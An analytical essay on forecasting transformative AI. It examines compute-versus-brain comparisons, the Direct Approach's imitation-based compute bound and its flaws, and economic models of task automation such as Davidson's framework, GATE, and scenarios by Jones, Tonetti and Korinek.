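Here he asks how much compute it takes to run AI at scale, where his earlier estimate concerned the search for an algorithm. He expects the first AI that can do all remote work to need at least as much computation as the people who do that work now. He therefore compares the world's AI chips with the world's brains:

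1. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second.
2. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹, or one two-thousandth of that.
3. If the price of computing keeps falling at its present rate, a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years.
4. Spending of $10 trillion a year would then buy about 10²⁶ FLOP per second, roughly ten times as much as all human brains.

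Erdil takes 2045 as a good default date for AI's work to overtake human work in economic importance. The date looks early given the investment involved, $10 trillion a year, which he calls enormous. But his figures imply an average growth rate of one doubling about every 1.4 years, and at that rate chips would match brains around 2040.

The brain estimate matters much more here than it did for the search. Chips would catch up around 2031 with Carlsmith's lower figure of 10¹³ FLOP per second per brain, and around 2049 with 10¹⁷.

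Erdil says that AI must match the people who do remote work, but in his comparison he counts everyone's brain around the clock. If one person in ten does remote work, for 2,000 hours a year, chips would need only 46 times their 2024 capacity, which they would reach around 2033 at the same growth rate.

Erdil considers reasons why AI might need less computation than people. Developers train a model once and can run any number of copies, and firms could use scarce chips to replace only their most productive workers. He replies that AI already has these advantages, yet revenue per chip had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, even though models had become much better. But that revenue reflects the tasks AI did in early 2025 and prices in a competitive market. A model that could do a whole remote job might earn far more per chip. Using revenue from early 2025 to predict what such a model would earn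 is the kind of extrapolation Erdil had warned against a month earlier.

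## Deriving a compute bound from imitation: the Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, base a theory-driven estimate on the pretraining scaling law rather than the brain. They work out how low a model's loss has to fall before an expert can't tell its output from a person's. This method, which forecasters call the Direct Approach, uses an argument about imitation in place of data on whether models succeed at a task. They wanted an alternative to Cotra's biological anchors, which gave a very wide range and made no predictions that could be tested before human-level AI exists.

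### Why imitation would be enough

The method assumes that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. If the model made mistakes that experts don't, a judge could use them to identify it. The converse is false, since a program can play Go brilliantly in a style no human would use.

Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of samples that a judge needs to distinguish it reliably from a human expert. A sample is a token for a language model, and could be one move in chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, he will rarely manage it within a single game, because most games are much shorter. The program must therefore play about as well as a grandmaster, or better.

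The Direct Approach compares what a model writes with what people write, not how well each predicts text. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) reports that models already predict text better than people do. They reached that point long before they could do most jobs.

### From loss to a number of tokens

An ideal judge knows exactly how likely a human author and the model are to write each possible next token. The judge starts at even odds and reads a text one token at a time. If the next token has a probability of 20% for the human and 10% for the model, the odds that a human wrote the text double. On a logarithmic scale, the evidence from each token is added together, and this token contributes ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Some other tokens will raise the odds that the model wrote the text.

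On average over human text, the evidence per token equals the model's loss minus the entropy of the text, which is the loss of an ideal predictor. This difference is the reducible loss in the scaling law if the fitted constant *E* equals the entropy. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) had already shown that the same difference determines how fast a detector's error rate falls as the text gets longer.

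The judge stops reading once it reaches a chosen confidence in either answer. For 90% confidence, the odds must reach 9 to 1, which takes ln 9, or 2.20 nats, of evidence. The judge is right nine times in ten and wrong once, so the net evidence when it stops averages 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.247 nats per token, so an ideal judge needs about seven tokens to identify its text.

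No person could do that. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge weighs the evidence in the same way but more slowly, by a constant factor that they call the slowdown. On average, a slowdown of 50 has the same effect as noticing the evidence in only one token out of 50. The whole calculation is then

$$k \approx s\,\frac{(2\gamma-1)\,\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{L-E}$$

where *k* is the k-performance in tokens, *s* the slowdown, γ the required confidence and *L* − *E* the reducible loss. With a slowdown of 50, the judge identifies Chinchilla after 356 tokens, or about 270 words.

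### From tokens to compute

Suppose an AI scientist has to keep up the imitation for 10,000 tokens, the length of a long research paper. With the same judge, the reducible loss has to fall to 50 × 1.76 / 10,000, or 0.0088 nats per token, which is 28 times lower than Chinchilla's.

According to the scaling law, the way to get there with the least compute is to train a model with 540 trillion parameters on 4 × 10¹⁷ tokens. That would take 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP, about two billion times as much as Chinchilla. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024, running at full speed, would have needed 10,000 years.

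The relationship between compute and k-performance is linear only when both scales are logarithmic, although Barnett and Besiroglu describe it as linear without that qualification. With these constants, k-performance grows as compute to the power 0.154, so doubling the length of a convincing imitation takes 91 times the compute, and making it ten times as long takes about three million times as much.

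The constants themselves have a flaw. *Chinchilla Scaling*, whose authors include Barnett and Besiroglu, found that the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit, which the original team confirmed. The published constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the original team's two other methods also gave about 20. The replication team couldn't get the original losses, so it read 240 of them from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again:

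$$L(N,D) = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The new constants agree with the ratio of 20, and they change the Direct Approach's answer a lot:

| At 90% confidence | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.247 nats | 0.157 nats |
| Tokens to identify Chinchilla, slowdown 50 | 356 | 561 |
| Tokens to identify Chinchilla, slowdown 10 | 71 | 112 |
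| Compute for 10,000 tokens, slowdown 50 | 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP | 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Compute for 10,000 tokens, slowdown 10 | 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP |

A lower slowdown means a sharper judge and so a stricter requirement, which raises the compute by a factor of thousands. The refit lowers the required compute by a factor of about 200 for the slower judge and 900 for the sharper one. The replication team left five unusual training runs out of the refit. Including them lowers the slower judge's requirement further, to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, put both sets of refitted constants into a version of Epoch AI's forecasting code and got earlier dates, especially with the five runs included.

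### An uncertain floor

The target of 0.0088 nats is much smaller than the uncertainty about the entropy of text. The refitted *E* has a standard error of 0.03 nats, and it differs from the original value by 0.12 nats. The replication team could read each loss from the chart's colours only to within about 0.01 nats, an error roughly as large as the target itself.

This matters because a judge's performance depends on the true entropy of text, not the fitted value *E*. If the true entropy is one standard error below *E*, even a model with unlimited compute and data would stay 0.03 nats above the true entropy. A judge with a slowdown of 50 would then identify the model after about 2,900 tokens, and no amount of compute could extend that to 10,000. If the true entropy is instead a little above *E*, the compute requirement is much lower than in the table.

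In his blog post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett acknowledged this weakness. He told a critic that a model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, would probably keep it from ever reaching the true entropy of English. He still saw no fundamental problem with treating *E* as the entropy if the class of possible models is broad enough. That may be right in principle, but a forecast that depends on the last hundredth of a nat needs a much more accurate measurement of *E* than anyone has.

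### Guesses about length and judges

Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of the slowdown, and few tasks have an obvious required length, so they averaged estimates of both from Epoch AI's staff. The 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 289 for the slowdown, and 3,129 and 141,714 tokens for the length.

With a slowdown of 53, in the middle of the staff's range, the requirement rises from 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the shorter length to 3 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the longer one. Even if the scaling law is exactly right, treating the two guesses as independent gives a distribution whose middle 80% covers about 18 orders of magnitude, not much narrower than Cotra's 22. Some of the distribution fell below 10²⁵ FLOP, which developers had already used without producing transformative AI, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to adjust it afterwards.

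Epoch AI's staff started their guesses about length from the scientific paper, which Epoch puts at 5,600 tokens on average, based on 8.4 pages of 500 words. Epoch chose this task because an AI that could write papers as good as real ones would probably transform the economy by automating science. But a product's length doesn't show how hard it was to make. The equation that sums up a physical theory is only a few tokens long but may have taken years to find. A clerk's note that an invoice matches a purchase order might be 50 tokens long, so by length alone Chinchilla would already be good enough to write it.

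As a shortcut, Barnett suggests choosing the slowdown by judging how long Chinchilla can stay coherent. Someone who thinks it can do so for a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a slowdown between 10 and 50. From this kind of reasoning, which depends on a person's impression of one model, he arrived at a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP and a hard upper limit of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP, both assuming 2022 algorithms.

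### Do people judge like slow statisticians?

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant and recommended publishing it, but the slowdown irritated him. He argued that people who knew they updated too slowly could correct for it. He suspected that human judges also misread evidence for one answer as evidence for the other.

Existing research supports him. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that people tend to think a human wrote a text when it is grammatical and uses short words and common word pairs. But model text has more correct grammar and more common word pairs than human text, so those two features are evidence that a model wrote it.

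The survey also cites an experiment in which people tried to tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. They were right 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with a constant slowdown. An ideal judge would need fewer than 20 tokens to be 99% sure about text from Chinchilla, a stronger model than GPT-3. Dividing the log-odds by 50 would reduce the judge's confidence but wouldn't change which answer looks more likely. People who differed from the ideal judge only by this slowdown would therefore have guessed right about nearly every article, even without feeling sure.

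The alternative version, in which judges notice only some of the evidence, fits this result better, but only if they noticed almost none of it. However, these judges were ordinary readers, and the Direct Approach assumes trained experts with tools. Language models trained to detect machine-written text do better than people, so an expert who used one would probably have a much smaller slowdown. By the table above, a smaller slowdown would raise the compute requirement enormously.

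Sempere was also unsure about the assumption that language is ergodic, meaning roughly that a long enough sample shows all of its statistical patterns. He wondered whether this holds for texts containing new scientific discoveries. The link between loss and detection doesn't seem to depend on this assumption. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if the reducible loss is *g* nats per token, any judge who sees the next *k* tokens of a text can flag the model's text more often than human text by at most √(*kg*/2). At 0.0088 nats per token, the limit is 21 percentage points for a judge who sees ten tokens at a time.

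### Rare mistakes and missing facts

A more serious problem for automating work is that the loss is an average over tokens, while a few tokens may decide whether the work is any good. Suppose a payment file has 1,000 tokens, and one of them determines which supplier gets the money. A model writes the rest exactly as a clerk would but gets that token wrong half the time. Its reducible loss is ln 2 / 1,000, or 0.0007 nats, and with a slowdown of 50 its k-performance is about 127,000 tokens. The model easily passes the 10,000-token test, even though half its payments go to the wrong supplier.

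A judge who looked up the right supplier would catch this within a few files. The premise about competence therefore still holds, but the calculation is wrong because it applies the same slowdown to an obvious mistake as to a faint statistical pattern. Sempere makes a similar objection about models that are usually convincing but occasionally make a revealing mistake, such as a badly drawn hand or an unnatural chess move. A reducible loss of 0.0088 nats would also allow a model to write complete nonsense at one token in every 114, which any reader would notice in fewer than 10,000 tokens.

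A model can also imitate the product of work without doing the work. Barnett admits that research involves experiments and data as well as writing, but argues that a really good paper presumably results from a process that includes all of them. This is usually true for a human author. A model that has only learned to predict papers can't determine what the result of an experiment will be, and in the scaling law that uncertainty is part of the entropy of text. A perfect imitator would fill the results table with plausible numbers, and a judge could show that they were invented only by repeating the experiment. Similarly, a model without access to the purchase orders could write convincing records of matches it never made. The premise is reliable only when the model has the same information as the person it imitates.

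### How far above the real requirement

Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper bound because copying people is enough for competence but not necessary. AI might find a better way to do a task than people use, or transform the economy without automating science. Sempere wanted them to stress this more and described the output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. The forecast depends on the scaling law continuing to hold and, as the payment example shows, on the required length being long enough and the slowdown being right. If any of these conditions fails, the true requirement could be higher than the bound.

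RL makes the bound less informative because it can make the model's text less like human writing. An expert might immediately recognise the model's long chains of reasoning as machine-written. The model's k-performance would then fall even as its competence rose, so k-performance would no longer track what developers are trying to improve.

The remaining claim is that imitation alone would be enough with a certain amount of compute. For software tasks, that amount already looks far too high. Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and many tasks of that length presumably involve well over 10,000 tokens of code and reasoning, yet nobody has had enough chips to train a model with 10³³ FLOP.

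Epoch AI allows for this by shrinking the distance between each requirement in the distribution and 10²⁵ FLOP to 5/7 of its original size on a logarithmic scale. For example, a requirement of 10³³ FLOP becomes about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI chose 5/7 because it judged that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high.

Barnett hoped somebody would try the approach with RL. An RL version would need a different starting point, because a reward has no equivalent of the entropy of text. The RL curves of Khatri and colleagues already measure success at the task, so a forecaster with such a curve doesn't need an imaginary judge.

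### From a compute bound to a date

A compute requirement becomes a date only with assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's model extends past trends in all three and counts transformative AI as having arrived once the largest affordable training run meets the requirement. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced some of these trends with forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 89 experts took part. The table compares the results:

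| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training spending, per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Gain from better algorithms, per year | 2.2–5.6 times | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own estimate for 2070 | | 3.75% | 16% |

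The tournament had no question about how much compute transformative AI needs, so all three columns use the guesses of Epoch AI's staff. The trends alone account for almost three decades of difference. Growth in spending matters most, closely followed by progress in algorithms. The later estimate of algorithmic progress in Astral Codex Ten's review, 3.0 times a year, is within Epoch AI's range and well above the other two. The spending forecasts also look too low, given how fast Nvidia's sales have grown since.

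The last row shows that the forecasters didn't believe the model's result even when it used their own inputs. Part of the gap comes from the tournament's definition of transformative AI, which required world output to rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year. That takes deployment as well as a capable model. But the superforecasters also gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has a comparably profound effect, so they must have doubted more than deployment.

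Epoch AI has since changed several inputs, and the median has moved to 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Convergence Analysis found that plausible changes to the slowdown and the required length could push the median decades later but could hardly bring it forward. Epoch AI already assumes that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP isn't enough, which leaves little room for earlier dates. It presents the output as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its staff's overall view. Barnett thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he expected existing models to be even worse.

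### The tests nobody seems to have run

Barnett and Besiroglu's best argument for their method is that people can test it. In one kind of experiment they proposed, volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Comparing the volunteers with an ideal judge would show how much slower they are and whether that slowdown is constant. In the other kind, researchers would calculate the compute needed to imitate experts at noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare it with the compute programs actually needed to master each game.

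Neither experiment seems to have a published result. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) applies the theory without testing it, using the same sequential test and slowdown to calculate how much text it takes to tell a leading model from a cheaper one. The experiment with judges would be more valuable, and it is cheap. The board games would be a weaker test, because a program that needed a billion times less compute than the bound would still be consistent with it, but they could show how loose the bound tends to be.

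Barnett and Besiroglu also asked for research on how loss relates to benchmark results. Krajewski and colleagues have since predicted benchmark accuracy directly from compute, so the theory of judges isn't needed for tasks that already have a test.

Barnett and Besiroglu say that their method has to be combined with scaling laws measured on economically valuable tasks before it can be applied to paid work. The constants they used describe web text. To bound the compute needed for invoice matching, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on records of clerks' work, including the documents the clerks saw, and measure how the loss falls. This is easier than grading thousands of finished matches, since measuring the loss doesn't require a human judge. But it requires the same records, which firms don't publish.

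## Models that assume a path from compute to automated tasks

Modelers linking AI investment to economic output have to specify what share of paid tasks AI can do at each level of compute, including levels no developer has reached. For computer vision, Lashkari and colleagues could take the costs from a measured scaling law. Nobody has such measurements for the whole economy, so modelers assume a curve.

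Three models assume that AI trained with more compute can automate more complex tasks. Davidson presented one in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. The economists Korinek and Suh published a similar model in 2024, and Epoch AI released *GATE* in 2025.

### The curve in GATE

In *GATE*, the share *f* of tasks that AI can do depends on three numbers. The initial share is *f*₀, and *T* is the effective compute at which AI can do every task. The FLOP gap, Δ, is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between the compute at which AI starts to automate new tasks and *T*. Until effective compute *C* reaches the gap, the share stays at *f*₀. Across the gap it rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

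$$f(C) = f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\frac{\Delta - \log_{10}(T/C)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the initial share is 10% and that full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP:

| Effective compute | Gap of eight orders of magnitude | Gap of four |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 10% | 10% |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 33% | 10% |
| 10³² FLOP | 55% | 10% |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 78% | 55% |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 100% | 100% |

At 10³² FLOP, AI can do more than half of all tasks on one curve and no more than it can today on the other. The curves have the same endpoints, so a forecaster who knew today's share and *T* exactly still couldn't choose between them. If effective compute keeps growing about 10.7 times a year, the shorter gap delays the start of automation by four years, and all of it then happens over the next four.

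Using more compute at run time also increases a model's capability. With the default settings, giving a model 100,000 times as much compute per task makes it as capable as one with about 300 times as much training.

### Where the three numbers come from

The default for full automation, 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, comes from Cotra's biological anchors. Users can set it anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

Epoch AI inferred the initial 10% share of automated tasks from spending on computing instead of counting the tasks. That spending had risen to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which in *GATE*'s equations implies that computers do 10% of tasks. Epoch AI also cites a study by Acemoglu and Restrepo that found a net change of about 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017.

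Davidson also starts from money but gets a share below 1%, because AI's revenue was less than 1% of world output. The two models count different things, since *GATE* includes ordinary computing, and they convert money into tasks at very different rates. *GATE* allows for automated tasks being much cheaper than human work, but this makes its 10% figure depend on the model's other assumptions, such as how much compute each task takes.

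The FLOP gap has the least support, and Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for it. Epoch AI argues that current AI can do some tasks that older systems couldn't, and that exposure studies suggest many more could follow within a decade. On past trends, compute grows by five orders of magnitude in a decade, so the curve starts to rise around that point. The slope therefore rests mainly on exposure scores, which depend heavily on the rater.

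With the default values, the gap is about six orders of magnitude, and the share of tasks automated stays at 10% until effective compute reaches about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 70,000 times the compute of the largest training run at the start of 2025. The jump in the best score on the Remote Labor Index suggests that this share has already started to rise for some freelance work, though freelance projects are a small and unusual part of the economy.

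Researchers could measure how automation changes with training compute by giving models a sample of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages, and recording the share each model completes without human help. If the share rose from 12% to 21% with ten times the compute, the slope would be nine percentage points per tenfold increase. They could then test a third model to check whether the slope is constant.

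Existing data fall short of this. The MIT survey relates success to release dates instead of compute, and the Remote Labor Index has too few projects.

### How long the gap takes to cross

Davidson, who introduced the FLOP gap, measures it from the point at which AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, from 10³² FLOP for 20% of tasks to 10³⁶ for all of them, with the algorithms of 2020. He thinks anything from one to eight is plausible, on this evidence:

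| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and two more steps of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
| A brain ten times as large might add 120 IQ points, which seems enough | About 2 |
| Some tasks may require training on problems that last a month instead of seconds | More than 5 |
| Firms find it hard to automate only part of a job, so useful partial automation may come late | Smaller |
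| 10²⁷ FLOP probably wouldn't be enough for 20% of tasks | Less than 9 |

None of them measures paid work. The second is a long extrapolation from small differences between people, and Davidson himself calls it heroic.

He then estimates how long it would take to cross the gap. If human investment alone drives progress, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. Under the same assumption, a gap of two takes two to three years, because developers could cover half of it quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run.

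Modeling investment more carefully raises the eight-year estimate to about 12 years. Including the effects of AI then lowers it to about five years, because AI automates part of the research on chips and algorithms and raises output, which pays for larger training runs. When Davidson draws the inputs at random from ranges he considers plausible, the median is 2.9 years, and 80% of the results lie between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

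The model estimates the years between AI that could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized it. The estimate therefore leaves out most of the delay between AI being able to do a task and firms using it for that task.

### Why output depends on the tasks left over

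Even a correct automation curve wouldn't directly predict output, because most work combines many tasks, and the ones people still do can limit the total. For example, an accounts department that can match any number of invoices may still be limited by how quickly its staff settle disputes with suppliers.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If *y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i*, total output is

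$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When σ is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts. The average speed of a journey over stretches of equal length is also a harmonic mean, and if half of the distance takes no time, that speed only doubles. Likewise, if the amount of labour in each remaining task stays fixed, unlimited productivity on half of the tasks only doubles output.

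Output can rise further if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. *GATE* models only the two extremes, in which all of them move immediately or none ever does. The table shows the maximum increase in output if AI did a given share of tasks in unlimited amounts, ignoring any shortage of machines and buildings. Davidson's best guess corresponds to an elasticity of 0.67.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.67, workers stay | σ = 0.67, workers move |
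|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

At 50% automation, the ceiling on output ranges from two to eight times its present level, depending on two assumptions unrelated to AI's abilities. The guess about the FLOP gap matters about as much. In the earlier illustration, at 10³² FLOP and an elasticity of 0.5, raising the gap from four to eight doubles the ceiling if workers stay and quadruples it if they move.

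Shortages of machines and buildings limit how much AI can raise output. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI for every cognitive task would raise output only about sixfold if the economy had no additional capital.

### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, look for evidence on these limits in US history. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". Studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital typically find an elasticity of around 0.5. Firms can respond to a change in wages by automating more tasks, so these estimates overstate how easily firms can replace labour when the set of automated tasks is fixed. Jones and Tonetti therefore put the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 or lower. By this argument, *GATE*'s default of about 0.6 is probably a little high, because it comes from estimates for the aggregate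 economy.

Spending on computers also suggests that computing can't easily replace other inputs. If it could, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it. The share of US business income that goes to computers and related technology rose to about 4.3% around 2000 but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously.

Jones and Tonetti also split past growth in productivity into two parts:

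$$\text{productivity growth} = g + s_K \times m$$

Here *g* is the contribution of people getting better at their tasks and of everything else that affects all tasks, *m* is how much faster machines improve than people, and *s*ₖ is capital's share of income. US business productivity grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share averaged 0.35. Machines improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that by capital's share gives a contribution of at least 1.75 points a year, which is more than all of the growth, so *g* was negative.

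If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, essentially all of this growth would have disappeared. Better machines raised output because firms kept giving them more kinds of work. This supports the weak-links idea, but it also means AI could raise growth a lot if it spread to new tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future and find that growth accelerates slowly. Output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would be at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. The simulated path is very similar for the first 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep a few.

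The paper is a preliminary draft, and its weakest input is the share of tasks that firms have automated, which forecasters also lack for the future. No official series records this share for past years such as 1970, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate it. They warn that better data could change the results. They also assume that the next tasks to be automated use at least as much labour as the average remaining task, and justify this with Moravec's paradox, which Narayanan disputes.

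### Precise answers from guessed inputs

An explicit model makes it easy to see which assumptions lead to a given date. Users can change the inputs to Davidson's model on the web and see the result. John Crox did this when he updated the date for human-level AI to 2030. A reader commenting on the summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

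Kannegieter's review gives five arguments for later dates. One of them can be tested with an existing setting in Davidson's model. If researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work than Davidson assumed, the predicted date of full automation moves from 2040 to 2045. The argument that poor training data will slow progress can't be tested this way, because the model has no input for data. Kannegieter also doubted that the methods of 2020 could ever produce reliable abstract reasoning. That doubt looks weaker now that models are much better at mathematics.

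Davidson labels his guesses as guesses and adjusts the final distribution by eye for what the model leaves out. His 80% range runs from 0.3 to 20 years. It is therefore only partly fair to say that his precise outputs hide guessed inputs. People who repeat "three years" without that range make his estimate sound more precise than it is.

A more serious limit is that sensitivity tests change the numbers in a model but usually not its structure. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP, a thousand times Davidson's guess, while AI still needs 10³² FLOP to do 20% of tasks. This evidence doesn't concern easy tasks, but his code spaces all tasks in proportion to the gap between these two figures, so the compute needed for the first 5% falls by a factor of 12. The model assumes that investment surges once AI can do 6% of tasks, so the surge now comes about two and a half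 years earlier.

*GATE* has an optional setting for uncertainty with a similar limit. It models investors who don't know whether automation will reach 100% of tasks or level off earlier. Every scenario they consider follows the true curve until it levels off, and the true curve always reaches 100%. The setting can therefore show how doubt reduces investment, but not what happens if AI actually stops at 60% of tasks. Epoch AI notes that the framework could use any other curve, though someone would still have to choose it.

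### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, leaves out compute. It directly assumes how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it improves each task, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks appear. It also assumes how hard it is for workers to change occupation and how slowly wages adjust.

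| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output in 2030 compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output grows 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They compare this scenario with Davidson's model, Korinek and Suh's model, and *GATE*. They say their scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities.

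This avoids false precision, but it gives a finance ministry no reason to plan for one scenario over another. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answers lead to roughly the substantial scenario. The survey shows what the public expects, but most respondents have no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve.

Charles Jones is an author of both this paper and the historical study with Tonetti, and both treat tasks as complements. One includes a scenario in which output is 32% higher by 2030, while the other projects a 4% gain by 2040. Most of that difference must come from how fast AI takes over tasks, which nobody has measured.

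The elasticity is also uncertain. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, a value that goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below one to above one. If the elasticity is above one, the remaining tasks do not cap output.

The models also differ on the effect of faster research. In Davidson's simulations, automation cuts the time to cross the gap by more than half, partly by speeding up AI research. In all three 2026 scenarios, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because physical tasks limit the effect. Korinek and colleagues say this is likely a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

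The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. The small effects on employment so far fit both the modest scenario and the first years of the extreme one. Repeated tests of AI on paid tasks could distinguish the scenarios sooner than economic statistics, because AI has to be able to do the work before it can change output.
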